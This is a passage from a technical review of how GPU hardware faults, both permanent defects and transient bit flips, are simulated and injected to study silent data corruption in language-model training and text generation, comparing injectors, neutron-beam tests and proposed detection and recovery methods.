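These results also apply only to transient faults. Chang, Lym and colleagues left out permanent faults because those that frequently cause errors are usually detected. But the defective GPUs at ByteDance show that a permanent defect can cause errors very rarely. Recent work still relies on single bit flips. Chai and colleagues inject up to eight faults into one run of a language model, but they choose each fault independently, and each flips only one bit.

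### What permanent defects do to a GPU's output

The most detailed public evidence on permanent defects comes from gate-level simulations by Tung and colleagues at NVIDIA. They reduced their GPU model to two streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that do a GPU's computing, compared with 80 in NVIDIA's older V100. Each run contained one stuck-at fault, a point in the circuit held at 0 or 1.

The simulated GPU ran 63 small test programs. Each performed one kind of arithmetic, such as addition or matrix multiplication, in one number format, on inputs from one of three pattern generators. The campaign took more than three million simulator-hours. It produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption, and 28,000 cases in which the program hung or the hardware reported an error. The silent cases contained about 600 million corrupted values.

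| What the correct value became | Share of corrupted values |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Another ordinary wrong value | 48.31% |
| Plus infinity | 0.49% |
| NaN | 0.39% |
| Minus infinity | 0.13% |

Many training programs check for NaN and infinity. Only about 1% of corrupted values are NaN or infinity, but a single one is enough to expose a defect that corrupts many values at once.

The kind of error depends on where the defect is. Defects in the control logic, which distributes work, often corrupted 20–75% of a multiprocessor's output, mostly leaving zeros. Defects in caches and other data buffers also corrupted many values, but mostly left incorrect nonzero values. Defects in arithmetic circuits usually corrupted fewer values each. Among these circuits, the tensor cores, which multiply matrices, were particularly likely to produce NaN or infinity.

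In the simulated GPU, one-bit errors made up under 40% of the ordinary wrong values. Tung and colleagues contrast this with an Alibaba study of faulty CPUs, in which 72–98% of bit-flip errors changed one bit. In the simulated GPU, the lowest bits flipped most often and the exponent bits least often, which Tung and colleagues attribute to the simpler circuits that handle exponents.

The difference between GPUs and CPUs may partly reflect where researchers measured the errors. Tung and colleagues examined finished outputs, and later arithmetic can turn a one-bit error into an error of several bits. For example, 7 and 8 differ by only 1, but in binary they are 0111 and 1000, which differ in all four bits. The 40% figure is therefore strong evidence against flipping single bits in a finished tensor, but weaker evidence against flipping a bit in an intermediate result and letting the GPU finish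 the calculation.

The wrong values also appeared at regular intervals. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, and a defect tends to affect the same positions across warps. Defects in tensor cores produced patterns that repeated every 16 values. For 32-bit numbers, the interval was 4 values for defects in the ordinary arithmetic units and 2 for some defects in the control logic.

### A more realistic way to corrupt a tensor

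Tung and colleagues turn these measurements into a template for software injection. It keeps the main features of the gate-level errors without simulating any gates:

1. Choose the operation, the number format and the defective part of the chip, and load the error statistics for that combination.
2. Treat the output tensor as one long row of values and cut it into chunks that match the repeating pattern.
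3. Choose which positions in each chunk to corrupt, following the measured pattern.
4. For each chosen value, draw one outcome: zero, NaN, plus or minus infinity, or an ordinary wrong value.
5. For an ordinary wrong value, draw the bits to flip from the measured distributions.

Suppose the output is a 400 × 400 matrix and the defect corrupts every sixteenth value, or 10,000 of the 160,000. Because 400 is a multiple of 16, the corrupted values fill 25 evenly spaced columns. The next table applies the study's overall shares to these 10,000 values and compares the expected result with that of the usual method, which flips one random bit in each of 10,000 randomly chosen BF16 values.

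| | Template | One random flip per value |
|---|---|---|
| Values set to zero | 5,068 | Almost none |
| NaN or infinity | 101 | Depends on the original values |
| Ordinary values with one wrong bit | Fewer than 1,933 | Nearly all the rest |
| Ordinary values with several wrong bits | More than 2,898 | None |
| Position of the errors | 25 regular columns | Scattered |

Single flips thus account for less than a fifth of the ordinary wrong values and zeros that the template produces. The random method also hits the wrong bits. About 5,000 of the 10,000 flips land in the BF16 exponent, 4,375 in the mantissa and 625 in the sign. About 625 of the exponent flips hit the highest exponent bit, which turns most weights into huge numbers. A simple limit on the size of numbers would catch these huge values but none of the zeros. A single flip almost never produces a zero, because that requires the original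 number to have exactly one 1 among its bits, as 2.0 does.

The example uses the overall shares for simplicity. In a real campaign, the engineer would use the statistics for the chosen part of the chip, and so would inject many more zeros for control logic than for tensor cores. Tyagi and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Tung's, replay over 6,000 simulated hardware signatures during training. However, they favour single-bit flips over multi-bit patterns, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of under 40%.

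### How far the gate-level results reach

The shares count corrupted values rather than defects, so defects that corrupt many values weigh heavily in them. Each case of silent corruption contributed 24,000 values on average, but the outputs ranged from 1.8 kilobytes to 64 megabytes. A defect that ruined half of the largest output would corrupt about 8 million 32-bit numbers, and 75 such cases out of 25,000 would supply all 600 million values. Half of the corrupted values became zero, but that does not mean that half of the defects produce zeros. An engineer should first choose a defect and then generate all its errors together. Applying the overall shares to every tensor would imitate an average of many defects, which may not resemble any real one.

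Some of the zeros also come from the experimental setup. The output memory contained zeros at the start of each run, so a defect that prevented a calculation or sent its result to the wrong address left a zero behind. Tung and colleagues give this as a likely reason zeros were so common. Training programs often reuse memory without clearing it, so the same defect would leave an old number from an earlier calculation. That number could be a normal size, which would make the error harder to notice than a block of zeros. An injector could imitate this by leaving the memory's previous contents in place.

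The study leaves out timing faults, in which a signal arrives too late. Tung and colleagues argue that most delay defects would produce errors similar to those from stuck-at faults, because the wrong signal travels through the same circuits, but they did not test this. Chang, Yin and Erez (2019), in *Assessing The Impact of Timing Errors on HPC Applications*, simulated timing errors caused by drops in voltage. If a signal is late, the circuit may keep the bit from the previous calculation, so an error can occur only where the old and new bits differ. For example, if the previous result was 1111, the correct new result is 0010, and every bit except the lowest arrives late, the circuit outputs 1110.

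In these simulations, timing errors nearly always affected low-order bits, whereas errors from particle strikes were spread more evenly. Neither random single-bit flips nor repeating the previous result reproduced the timing errors well. The concentration in low-order bits fits the pattern Tung and colleagues found, but a voltage drop affects many circuits at once, while a defect may slow down only one. Timing errors also depend on the previous calculation, and a template that corrupts each output independently omits that dependence.

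Another limitation is that the inputs came from pattern generators, which exercise a circuit well but don't produce numbers distributed like a model's weights and activations. In simulations of an adder by Chang, Lym and colleagues, errors in different exponent bits tended to occur together when the inputs came from one scientific program but not when they came from another. The shares could therefore change if someone repeated the campaign with data from a real training run.

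The study also provides no bit-flip pattern for final BF16 values, even though some tests used BF16 inputs. Tensor cores add up BF16 products in 32-bit format, and Tung and colleagues examined those sums. Converting a sum to BF16 rounds away the lowest 16 of its 23 mantissa bits. Because low-order bits flipped most often, many of the errors would disappear or leave only a small rounding difference. Corrupting the 32-bit sum before conversion would therefore produce more realistic BF16 errors than applying the 32-bit flip pattern directly to the BF16 value.

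### Comparing injected faults with neutron damage

Researchers can also cause real faults by placing a running GPU in a neutron beam more than 100 million times as intense as the natural radiation at sea level. They don't need to choose a fault model, because the particles strike the whole chip. But they see only the output and usually can't tell which part of the chip was hit. One solution, used in *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates* (2020), is to run test programs that each repeat a single type of instruction and measure how often particle strikes corrupt it.

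Fernandes dos Santos, Hari and colleagues combined such measurements with fault injection. For each instruction type, they multiplied the measured error rate by the probability that an injected single bit flip would affect the program's output. They then adjusted for how heavily the program used the GPU and added up the contributions to predict its error rate. When they ran the complete programs in the beam, the predicted rate of silent corruption was within a factor of five of the measured rate for most programs. This is accurate enough for a rough estimate, but not for choosing between two designs whose error rates differ by a factor of two.

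The same method underestimated crashes and other detected errors by orders of magnitude. Most of these errors came from schedulers and other parts of the GPU that an instruction-level injector can't reach.

Single flips are less reliable for predicting how serious the corruption is. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues tested YOLOv3, a neural network that finds objects in images. They called an error critical if it changed which objects the network found or how it classified them. With NVBitFI, they injected single flips, random values in one thread, and random values or zeros across a whole warp. The next table shows the share of silent errors that were critical. They report the beam figures directly, and the others are calculated from ratios and percentages they report.

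| Source of the faults | 16-bit numbers | 32-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron beam | 21% | 27% |
| Mixture of all four injected faults | about 24% | about 27% |
| Single flips only | about 7% | about 3% |

Results from matrix multiplication help explain the gap. Most errors in the beam affected several values in the output matrix, often in a line or a rectangular block, whereas injected single bit flips always corrupted just one value. When the researchers instead corrupted a whole warp, and the GPU did not use its tensor cores, at least 95% of the resulting errors formed blocks. The GPU's error-correcting code removed many of the errors that affected only one value or one line, so blocks made up a larger share of the errors that remained.

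The close match between the mixture and the beam is less conclusive than it looks. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues chose the mixture without measuring how often each of its four faults occurs, and another mixture would have given a different result. With 32-bit numbers, for example, about 50% of the silent errors caused by random values across a warp were critical. They also injected faults only while the network processed images that had already led to critical errors in the beam, which probably raised the critical share for every kind of injected fault. With ordinary images, the critical share for single flips might have been even further below the beam's.

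The beam tests support injecting errors that spread across many values, but they can't confirm Tung and colleagues' percentages. Tung and colleagues simulated permanent defects, whereas neutrons cause transient faults, and the GPUs in the beam tests belonged to two older generations. For permanent defects, the closest physical comparison so far is the faulty ByteDance GPU whose wrong values also appeared at regular intervals.

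## How can lasting hardware faults be injected into model training?

Simulating a GPU gate by gate is far too slow for training a model, so researchers studying a defect that lasts for thousands of training steps have to imitate the errors it causes. Tyagi and colleagues' LLM-PRISM records errors from simulated circuits and replays them inside a training program. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* describes experiments that instead flipped bits in the inputs of a real GPU's matrix-multiply instructions.

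### From a simulated defect to a corrupted training step

LLM-PRISM starts from the detailed circuit design of NVIDIA's H100, the same GPU that ran the training experiments. Tyagi and colleagues recorded calculations from a training job and fed them to simulations of the GPU's arithmetic circuits, tensor cores, registers and caches. Each simulation held one point in the circuit at 0 or 1, and larger units received proportionally more of these faults. The simulations produced over 6,000 error signatures, but the training experiments used only those from faults that had escaped the chip's own error detection.

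The pattern of corruption varies across the published examples. A fault in a tensor core corrupted three-by-three patches of values, always in the same bit. A fault in an ordinary arithmetic unit left most results correct but occasionally produced a huge outlier, and a fault in a cache line corrupted a whole row of a matrix.

Tyagi and colleagues built the injector into Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's open-source software for training language models on many GPUs. Seven parameters define a fault site:

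| Parameter | What it determines | During a run |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Which GPU is faulty | Fixed |
| Fault checkpoint | The step at which injection starts | Fixed |
| Error rate *r* | The chance of corruption at each eligible step | Fixed |
| Training phase | Whether the error hits activations, gradients of a layer's inputs or gradients of its weights | Drawn anew |
| Layer | Which layer of the model | Drawn anew |
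| Tile and fault density | Which block of the matrix, and how much of it | Drawn anew |
| Bit-flip profile | Which bits flip | Drawn anew |

The rank, starting step and error rate stay fixed because they describe the defect. The rest varies because the faulty circuit receives different work at each step. Each matrix multiplication in the forward pass leads to two in the backward pass, one for the gradients of the layer's inputs and one for those of its weights. The injector chooses among these three phases with equal probability, so two thirds of the errors fall in the backward pass.

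At each eligible step, the injector corrupts the chosen tile with probability *r*, independently of other steps. Setting *r* = 1 simulates a constant defect that corrupts the tile at every eligible step, while *r* = 0.001 simulates an intermittent defect that corrupts it at one eligible step in a thousand on average.

This repetition sets LLM-PRISM apart from most earlier work. The largest training campaign in Tyagi and colleagues' comparison, by Pengfei Yu, Jingjing Gu and colleagues (2025), injected only transient faults across its more than 300,000 runs. Unlike LLM-PRISM, it also injected faults into the optimizer's stored state.

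### What recurring faults did to GPT-2

Tyagi and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, from scratch on 16 GPUs, one of them faulty. They completed 7,664 runs, 4,681 with the small version (124 million weights) and 2,983 with the medium one (355 million). They judged each finished model by its perplexity (the exponential of the loss; lower is better). The fault-free value was 28.54. Because fault-free runs differed by up to 1%, the researchers counted a model as unchanged if it came within 1% of that value. Between 57% and 76% of runs met this test, depending on the model and number format.

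The loss curves showed four failure modes:

| Failure mode | What the loss does | What happens in training |
|---|---|---|
| Spike and recover | Jumps now and then, but returns to normal | A few steps produce NaN, and the program skips them |
| Spike and degrade | Jumps often, then keeps rising | The program skips so many updates that the model stops learning |
| Silent degradation | Settles above the normal curve | Wrong but finite numbers bias the weights |
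| Gradual drift | Looks normal | Small errors, mostly in the backward pass, push the weights off course |

Recovery depends on a check that many 16-bit training programs use. These programs multiply the loss by a large factor so that small gradients don't round to zero. If the loss becomes NaN or infinite, they skip the update and halve the factor. When Tyagi and colleagues switched this check off in FP16 training, crashes replaced spike-and-recover as the main harmful outcome at fault rates of 0.05 and above. With the check on, frequent faults can still trigger repeated halvings until the factor collapses.

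At fault rates from 0.001 to 0.01, the final perplexity was indistinguishable from fault-free training. It got worse only at rates of 0.05 and above, where the worst runs were much worse than the typical one. In FP16 with a fault at every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, but the 95th percentile was 192.4. Faults that began early in training did more damage than those that began late.

Errors in the gradients of weights did little harm, while errors in activations or in the gradients of inputs crashed about 60% of runs at similar error rates. Tyagi and colleagues attribute this partly to averaging, because with *N* GPUs, an error in one GPU's weight gradient shrinks to 1/*N* of its size. Averaging can't fully explain the difference, because in data-parallel training an activation error also reaches the other GPUs only through averaged weight gradients. A more likely explanation is that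 an error in an activation or input gradient spreads to the gradients of many layers, whereas an error in one weight gradient stays in that matrix.

The loss can also look normal when a model is damaged. At rates of 0.01 and above, the weights moved steadily away from those of the fault-free model, even in runs with a normal-looking loss. Ma and colleagues saw the same drift on real faulty hardware. Drift by itself doesn't make a model worse, so Tyagi and colleagues tested some of the medium models on two language tasks: choosing a missing word in a children's story and working out what a pronoun refers to. Models from spike-and-recover and gradual-drift runs scored below the fault-free model on both, despite near-normal perplexity. It is unclear how much of this drop is due to the faults, because the comparison gives no range of scores for repeated fault-free training.

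### How FP8 can be both the most and the least resilient format

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8, an 8-bit number format, as the most resilient, ahead of BF16 and FP16, although FP8 runs crashed most often. The next table gives the results for the small model, with the last two columns calculated from the published crash and degradation rates.

| Format | Crashed | Finished, perplexity changed | Finished, unchanged | Changed, as a share of finished runs |
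|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 16.7% | 11.0% | 72.3% | 13.2% |
| BF16 | 26.9% | 6.3% | 66.8% | 8.6% |
| FP8 | 41.9% | 0.5% | 57.6% | 0.9% |

The ranking compares how widely the final perplexities spread, so it leaves out crashed runs, which have no final perplexity. FP8 did best by far among the runs that finished, but it had the fewest good outcomes counting crashed runs.

The ranking that matters depends on how much harm each kind of failure does. After a crash, engineers can return to a checkpoint and look for the faulty GPU, but a silently degraded model may go unnoticed until the whole training budget is spent. With FP8, nearly all harmful corruption led to crashes, which is useful, but FP8 did not withstand the faults better.

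Tyagi and colleagues' explanation for the ranking is also shaky. They attribute the higher crash rates of BF16 and FP8 to a narrower range of representable numbers, but BF16 has a much wider range than FP16. Flipping the highest exponent bit can multiply a BF16 number by 2¹²⁸ and an FP16 number by only 2¹⁶. That could explain why BF16 crashed more often than FP16, but not the crashes in FP8, which has fewer exponent bits than BF16.

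### Bit flips inside matrix multiplications

The Berlin researchers' injector flips chosen bits in an input register just before a matrix-multiply instruction and restores the register straight afterwards, so that each error spreads through the GPU's own arithmetic. It can inject faults into the same part of the chip repeatedly, for as many training steps as the user chooses. The researchers trained Llama-type models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights, in BF16 on a single GPU.

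They first tested every bit position on the smallest model. Flips in the sign, the mantissa and the three lowest exponent bits had no measurable effect on the loss after 1,000 steps. Flips in the next two exponent bits raised the loss, and flips in the top three led to NaN. Flipping the lowest bit that affected the loss changes a number by a factor of 2⁸, or 256.

Next they compared faults in the five matrix-multiply kernels of the forward pass with faults in the ten of the backward pass. Some forward faults raised attention scores to as much as 3 × 10²⁰, but the final loss hardly changed. Backward faults were far more harmful, raising the overall size of the gradient from its normal value of about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and sometimes to infinity.

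This result does not settle which stage needs the most protection. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in forward activations were about as dangerous as errors in input gradients, and Xia and colleagues found that faults in queries and keys during the forward pass caused lasting damage. Both teams corrupted tensors that had already been computed, and Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 values at a time in their main tests. The Berlin injector instead disturbed the inputs of instructions on one small part of the chip.

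The Berlin experiments also exposed a weakness in gradient clipping, a standard way to keep training stable. If the size ‖*g*‖ of the gradient exceeds a limit τ, the program replaces *g* with

(τ / ‖*g*‖) *g*.

This contained most of the damage. But if a fault makes ‖*g*‖ infinite, the factor τ / ‖*g*‖ becomes zero and wipes out the whole gradient. The optimizer then updates the weights using only earlier gradients. The researchers warn that in a data-parallel job, one faulty GPU could discard a step's work on thousands of healthy ones.

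Without clipping, a single corrupted gradient can stop training permanently, as it did in one run. The optimizer divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. One enormous gradient can make that average infinite, and every later update to the affected weights is then zero.

The loss also depended on how often faults occurred. After 1,000 steps, it was 4.30 without faults, 4.33 with faults in one step out of 100, 4.77 with faults in one step out of 10, and 7.38 with faults in every step. Faults in one step out of 1,000 had no measurable effect.

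### Detecting a harmful update and repeating the step

The Berlin researchers propose to watch how far the optimizer moves the weights. At each step *t*, they calculate the root-mean-square update in each group of weights and take the largest, *R*ₜ. The detector raises an alarm when

|*R*ₜ − *R*ₜ₋₁| > μ / (α √Δ*G*ₜ).

Here μ is the average change in *R* during the early part of training, Δ*G*ₜ is the increase in the gradient's size since the previous step, and α sets the sensitivity. A sudden jump in the gradient lowers the threshold. The detector also raises an alarm whenever the gradient's size is infinite or NaN. The program then repeats the step with the same data and weights.

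To test this, the researchers trained each model for 10,000 steps and injected faults about once every 100 steps, each lasting one to five steps. They targeted exponent bits and kernels where faults had caused pronounced damage. The table shows the final loss.

| Model | No faults | Faults | Faults, with detection and repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million weights | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
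| 1.3 billion weights | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without protection, the faults cost 3,000 to 4,000 steps of progress. Detection slowed training by about 1% or less and removed the loss.

But the injector was off during every repeated step, so the repetition always succeeded, whereas on a defective GPU the fault may return. The researchers expect the repeated result to differ in most cases, because the GPU doesn't always assign the same work to the same circuits. Deterministic training weakens this argument. In some kernels, Zheng and colleagues assign each row to a fixed part of the GPU, and they found defects that appeared in 100% of replays. If both attempts give the same wrong answer, the check treats the alarm as false and accepts the bad update. Repeating the step on another GPU would avoid this problem.

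Xia and colleagues, a rival team, also got less favourable results when they ran the detector on a Llama model with one billion weights and a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. Their injector flipped four random bits in each corrupted value. With 100,000 corrupted values per event, training diverged without protection, but the detector kept the final loss within 0.006 of the fault-free value. With only ten corrupted values per event, it removed less than 40% of the excess loss. Small groups of errors apparently changed the weights without producing an update large enough to trigger the detector. The team measured a slowdown of 11–12%, compared with about 1% in Berlin.

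Their own defence shows how much a protection method can depend on the fault model. They multiply the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass, which makes all gradients larger, and divide the gradients by the same number before the update. For example, a gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, has the exponent field 01101011, and flipping the fourth bit from the left multiplies the gradient by 65,536. After scaling, the field is 01111010, and the same flip divides the gradient by 65,536, which does far less harm. In the tests with ten corrupted values, scaling alone cut the Llama model's excess loss from 0.0172 to 0.0003. But scaling helps by making exponent flips less harmful, and these were the least common flips in Tung and colleagues' gate-level simulations. It would not help if a defect turned a gradient into zero.

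### How realistic are these faults?

The two injectors are realistic in different ways. LLM-PRISM takes its error patterns from simulated hardware and can corrupt several parts of a model. With the Berlin injector, the error spreads through computation on a real GPU. However, that injector covers only matrix multiplication, where corruption first appeared on four of ByteDance's 23 defective GPUs.

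Many real defects cause errors only for certain numbers in the calculation, but neither injector models this dependence. LLM-PRISM treats it as chance, with *r* as the share of inputs that expose the defect. This is reasonable as a long-run average, but it gets the timing wrong if those inputs come in groups, for instance because one layer's activations have grown into a range that exposes the defect. Errors on Ma and colleagues' real nodes came in bursts, and one node matched its healthy partner for the first 450 steps. With independent draws at *r* = 0.01, the chance of 450 steps in a row without a fault is 0.99⁴⁵⁰, or about 1%.

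Bursts may do somewhat more damage than scattered faults, but the evidence for this is less clear. In the Berlin experiments, a single burst of nine faulty steps left the loss at 4.35, while about ten faults scattered over the run left it at 4.33. The loss was slightly higher after the burst even though that model had nearly 500 clean steps to recover, but the results of the two experiments overlap.

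LLM-PRISM's injection rates are high. The lowest it reports is one corrupted step in a thousand, whereas Google's defective accelerators had a median of one wrong output per 45 days of checking, or one in about 390,000 steps if a step takes ten seconds. Some ByteDance GPUs produced errors seconds apart, so the higher rates are possible but represent the worst devices. The 57–76% share of unharmed runs depends on how many runs Tyagi and colleagues assigned to each rate, so it is not the probability that a real defect leaves a model unharmed. That probability could be higher at realistic rates, since even *r* = 0.01 had no visible effect on perplexity, but real training runs also last much longer.

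The errors also differ in size. On Ma and colleagues' 15 faulty nodes, corruption changed the gradient by at most 5.1% in any step, while the most harmful Berlin faults made the gradient many times larger. Increases that large do occur on real hardware, but a detector tuned on them would probably miss most of the corruption Ma and colleagues measured.

LLM-PRISM's bit patterns are also questionable. Its injector favours single-bit flips, although they were a minority in the gate-level data. It also flips bits where a real stuck-at fault would force them to one value. For example, a defect that holds the highest exponent bit of a BF16 output at 1 turns 0.75 into about 2.55 × 10³⁸ but leaves 4.0 unchanged, because that bit is already 1. Flipping that bit instead turns 4.0 into nearly zero, an error this defect could never cause.

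LLM-PRISM also draws a new bit pattern each time the fault becomes active. If it draws from the whole collection of signatures, one run mixes the symptoms of many defects. Real defects can be much more consistent. When Lei and colleagues repeated a faulty matrix multiplication, they got only three different wrong results.

### Do results from small models carry over to large ones?

The injection studies don't show clearly whether model size changes the effect of a fault. In FP16, 11.0% of all LLM-PRISM runs with the small GPT-2 finished with a changed perplexity, compared with 13.8% for the medium one. In the Berlin experiments, the same kind of fault raised the loss by 0.11, 0.12 and 0.08, from the smallest model to the largest. But the largest model had only three runs and a different mix of flipped bits.

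Real faulty hardware provides better evidence. In *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025) trained models on 12 faulty nodes at Amazon and varied the hidden size, which is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. One node made no errors at a hidden size of 1,024, the size used in GPT-2 Medium, but made errors at 2,048. Another node computed correctly at 2,304 and gave an almost normal training curve at 4,096. At 6,144, it produced growing gradient spikes and finally NaN. When the researchers skipped the steps with NaN, training still diverged after about 1,500 steps.

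Pei and colleagues suggest two reasons: larger models use more of the chip, and their more extreme numbers turn into NaN more easily. Simple arithmetic adds a third. If each operation on a faulty circuit goes wrong with probability *q*, a step with *n* such operations contains at least one error with probability

*r* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If *q* = 10⁻⁹, *r* is 0.1% for a million operations and 63% for a billion, so the same defect can affect very few steps in one training job and most steps in another. How *n* changes with model size depends on how developers divide the model among GPUs.

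Larger models were not always harmed more. On the other nodes, the final loss of Pei and colleagues' three models rose by at most 0.13%. Training stability mattered more than size. Corruption raised the final loss by at most 0.17% with the default settings. When the learning rate was ten times higher, five nodes ended with a clearly worse loss than the healthy node, and training on one of them diverged. There was almost no damage at the same learning rate when the researchers started from a healthy checkpoint after the warm-up phase. This supports LLM-PRISM's finding that early faults are more harmful.

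Small models can therefore show how corruption harms training, and the hidden drift of the weights and the danger of early faults both appear on real hardware too. But small models are poor predictors of how often a defect will cause errors or what share of runs will fail. Zheng and colleagues replay the original production model for a similar reason, since a smaller one would change the kernels and number ranges that expose a defect.

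### What a value-dependent injector would need

An injector with value-dependent triggers would replace the constant *r* with a function *p*(*x*, *u*, *s*), which gives the chance of an error when circuit *u* processes inputs *x* while the chip is in state *s*. The state would include temperature, voltage, wear and, for timing faults, the previous inputs. The function has to remain a probability because Lei and colleagues' GPU usually gave the right answer even on inputs that could expose its defect. The rate of corrupted steps would then rise and fall as the model's numbers change during training.

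Researchers would have to measure this function on defective GPUs, and little public data exists. The two ByteDance studies mapped dangerous input ranges only for matrix multiplication, on at most four GPUs. Measuring can also change how the defect behaves. When Zheng and colleagues added heavy instrumentation, error rates fell on two GPUs, and NaN values appeared for the first time. It would be safer to run the kernel unmodified and compare its output with that of a healthy GPU.

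The injector would also have to simulate the same defect throughout a run. It would need a fixed circuit, a map from that circuit to positions in the output, and a rule that calculates the wrong value from the correct one. The fault should be able to start partway through training and become more frequent. The fault must also stay active when the program repeats a step, or recovery methods based on repetition will look better than they are.

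Speed is the main technical obstacle. An instruction-level injector like the Berlin injector can already read the input registers and select a part of the chip, but checking the inputs of every instruction would slow training severely. A faster design could first check whether a tile contains numbers in the dangerous range, and run the detailed fault model only on tiles that do. Injectors for ordinary processors already take a similar approach, combining fast execution with gate-level simulation of a single instruction.

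## How can hardware faults be injected while a model generates text?

A model generating text doesn't update its weights, so errors carry over from step to step through wrong tokens and the key-value cache. A corrupted cache can change later tokens even when the text so far is correct. An injector for text generation therefore has to control when a fault occurs as well as where. Huang and colleagues built LLMFI for this purpose because earlier injectors either supported only certain model designs or didn't account for the stages of generation.

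### How LLMFI injects a fault

LLMFI works at the tensor level, using PyTorch and Hugging Face Transformers, a popular library of language models. The user describes the fault in a configuration file, and LLMFI then takes four steps:

1. It selects the type of fault, either a computation fault in an activation or a memory fault in a weight, and the bit to flip.
2. It reads the model's structure and selects a location: a Transformer block (one of the model's repeated layers), a part of a block such as attention, or a single matrix. Developers name these parts differently, so LLMFI finds them by matching text patterns.
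3. It selects the stage: prefill, first token or a decode step.
4. It attaches a hook, a function that PyTorch runs just before or after a part of the model. For a memory fault, the hook changes a weight before the calculation. For a computation fault, it changes an activation afterwards.

A computation fault affects one pass through the model, while a corrupted weight stays wrong for the rest of the answer.

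LLMFI also controls generation one token at a time. It processes the whole prompt (the prefill) and keeps only the cache, then runs the last prompt token through the model again to produce the first token of the answer. This extra pass lets the user inject a fault into the first token without affecting the prefill. The extra pass and the hooks together make each answer about 10–15% slower.

LLMFI always takes the highest-scoring token, so any change in the answer comes from the fault and not from chance.

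### Which faults lowered accuracy

Huang and colleagues tested Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B on seven reasoning tasks, two multilingual tasks, two maths problem sets and two programming problem sets. They repeated every question ten times in each setting, flipping one bit at a random location in a Transformer block each time. The experiments took about 3,000 GPU-hours. The table shows average accuracy across the three models for three of the tasks, with activation faults before the slash and weight faults after it.

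| Task | No fault | Prefill | First token | Later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 83.7% | 82.8 / 82.1% | 79.5 / 83.1% | 83.7 / 83.7% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 61.2% | 60.4 / 59.3% | 60.0 / 59.0% | 60.5 / 60.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.4% | 40.2 / 38.2% | 38.5 / 37.4% | 42.0 / 41.9% |

In BoolQ the first token is the answer, so an activation fault at that step does the most harm. A weight fault at that step does less harm because the model uses the wrong weight on only one token before it answers. In maths and programming, weight faults do more harm than activation faults at every stage because they also affect the tokens that follow.

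Averaging partly explains the small drops for later tokens. In HumanEval, for example, the model could write up to 512 tokens, and many faults hit positions that didn't matter to the answer. Huang and colleagues therefore took one maths problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth step from 4 to 64. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most steps but fell by up to 10% at two of them. They suspect these two steps produce tokens that the rest of the solution depends on, such as numbers in a calculation.

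They also flipped bits directly in the key-value cache. On ARC, a set of school science questions, this lowered average accuracy by only 0.23 to 0.78 percentage points, but the effect differed greatly between layers. Phi scored 85.2% without faults, 82.5% with faults in layer 8's cache and 73.3% with faults in layer 9's.

Activation faults were slightly more harmful near the end of the model. In Phi, ARC accuracy was between 81.3% and 82.2% with faults in the first 29 blocks, and between 80.2% and 80.4% with faults in the last three. Huang and colleagues explain that later blocks can correct an error, but few blocks remain to correct one near the end. Within the last block, the most vulnerable part was the matrix that shrinks the activations back to their normal width, and the most resilient was the one that expands them. The researchers attribute this to the change in width, but the matrices'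 positions may also matter. The model adds the shrinking matrix's output directly to its running state, while the expanding matrix's output first passes through further calculations.

Flipping the highest exponent bit in FP16 activations reduced Phi's accuracy on BoolQ to 62.8%, while flipping other bits left it between 80.5% and 92.9%. Accuracy without faults was 84.0%, well below the top of that range, so differences of a few points in this experiment mean little. Quantized integers (weights rounded to a small set of whole numbers) were the most resilient number format, followed by FP16, 32-bit numbers and BF16. BF16 and 32-bit numbers both have eight exponent bits, but BF16 has half as many bits in total, so a random flip is twice as likely to hit an exponent bit.

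### Four proposed protections

Huang and colleagues used these results to design four protections:

- **Integer arithmetic** for the vulnerable shrinking matrices. On ARC, this raised Phi's accuracy under faults from 81.76% to 83.01%, but lowered its fault-free accuracy from 85.20% to 84.39%.
- **Checksums** on selected matrix multiplications. These recovered 80–90% of the accuracy lost to faults while covering about a third of the multiplication work.
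- **Generating the first token twice** and starting again if the two versions differ. This caught 82% of harmful faults in the prefill and first-token stages and delayed the first token by 3.4%.
- **More worked examples in the prompt.** Going from none to ten raised Phi's ARC accuracy under faults from 78.5% to 81.8%.

Integer arithmetic is hard to justify for reliability alone. If a share *f* of answers suffers a fault, it improves overall accuracy on ARC only when

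1.25*f* > 0.81(1 − *f*),

which means that faults must affect more than 39% of answers. The same calculation for BoolQ gives 31%. No usable GPU fails that often, so an operator would lose accuracy on healthy answers to protect against a rare event.

Generating the first token twice can miss a fault that corrupted the cache during prefill, because both versions use the same cache and can be the same wrong token. It can also miss a permanent defect that causes the same error both times.

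### Injecting faults into machine instructions

Chai and colleagues inject faults one level lower, using an extended version of NVBitFI. They first record the instructions that the GPU executes in a fault-free run. The injector then picks an instruction, one of its input registers and a bit in that register, and flips the bit once when the instruction runs. They tested two sizes each of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, from 124 million to 3.2 billion weights.

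With one fault, 21.7% of runs crashed or produced at least one different token, and with eight faults, 85.6% did. If eight faults each had an independent 21.7% chance of doing this, they would affect 1 − 0.783⁸, or 85.9%, of runs. The faults therefore seem to act almost independently.

Crashes were far more common than silent changes at nearly every bit position. More than 90% of the crashes came from invalid addresses, registers or operands. Chai and colleagues also traced 200 silent errors through the machine code and found that 89% involved a wrong number and 11% a wrong address. In one of the address errors, the GPU calculated a value correctly but wrote it to the wrong place in memory.

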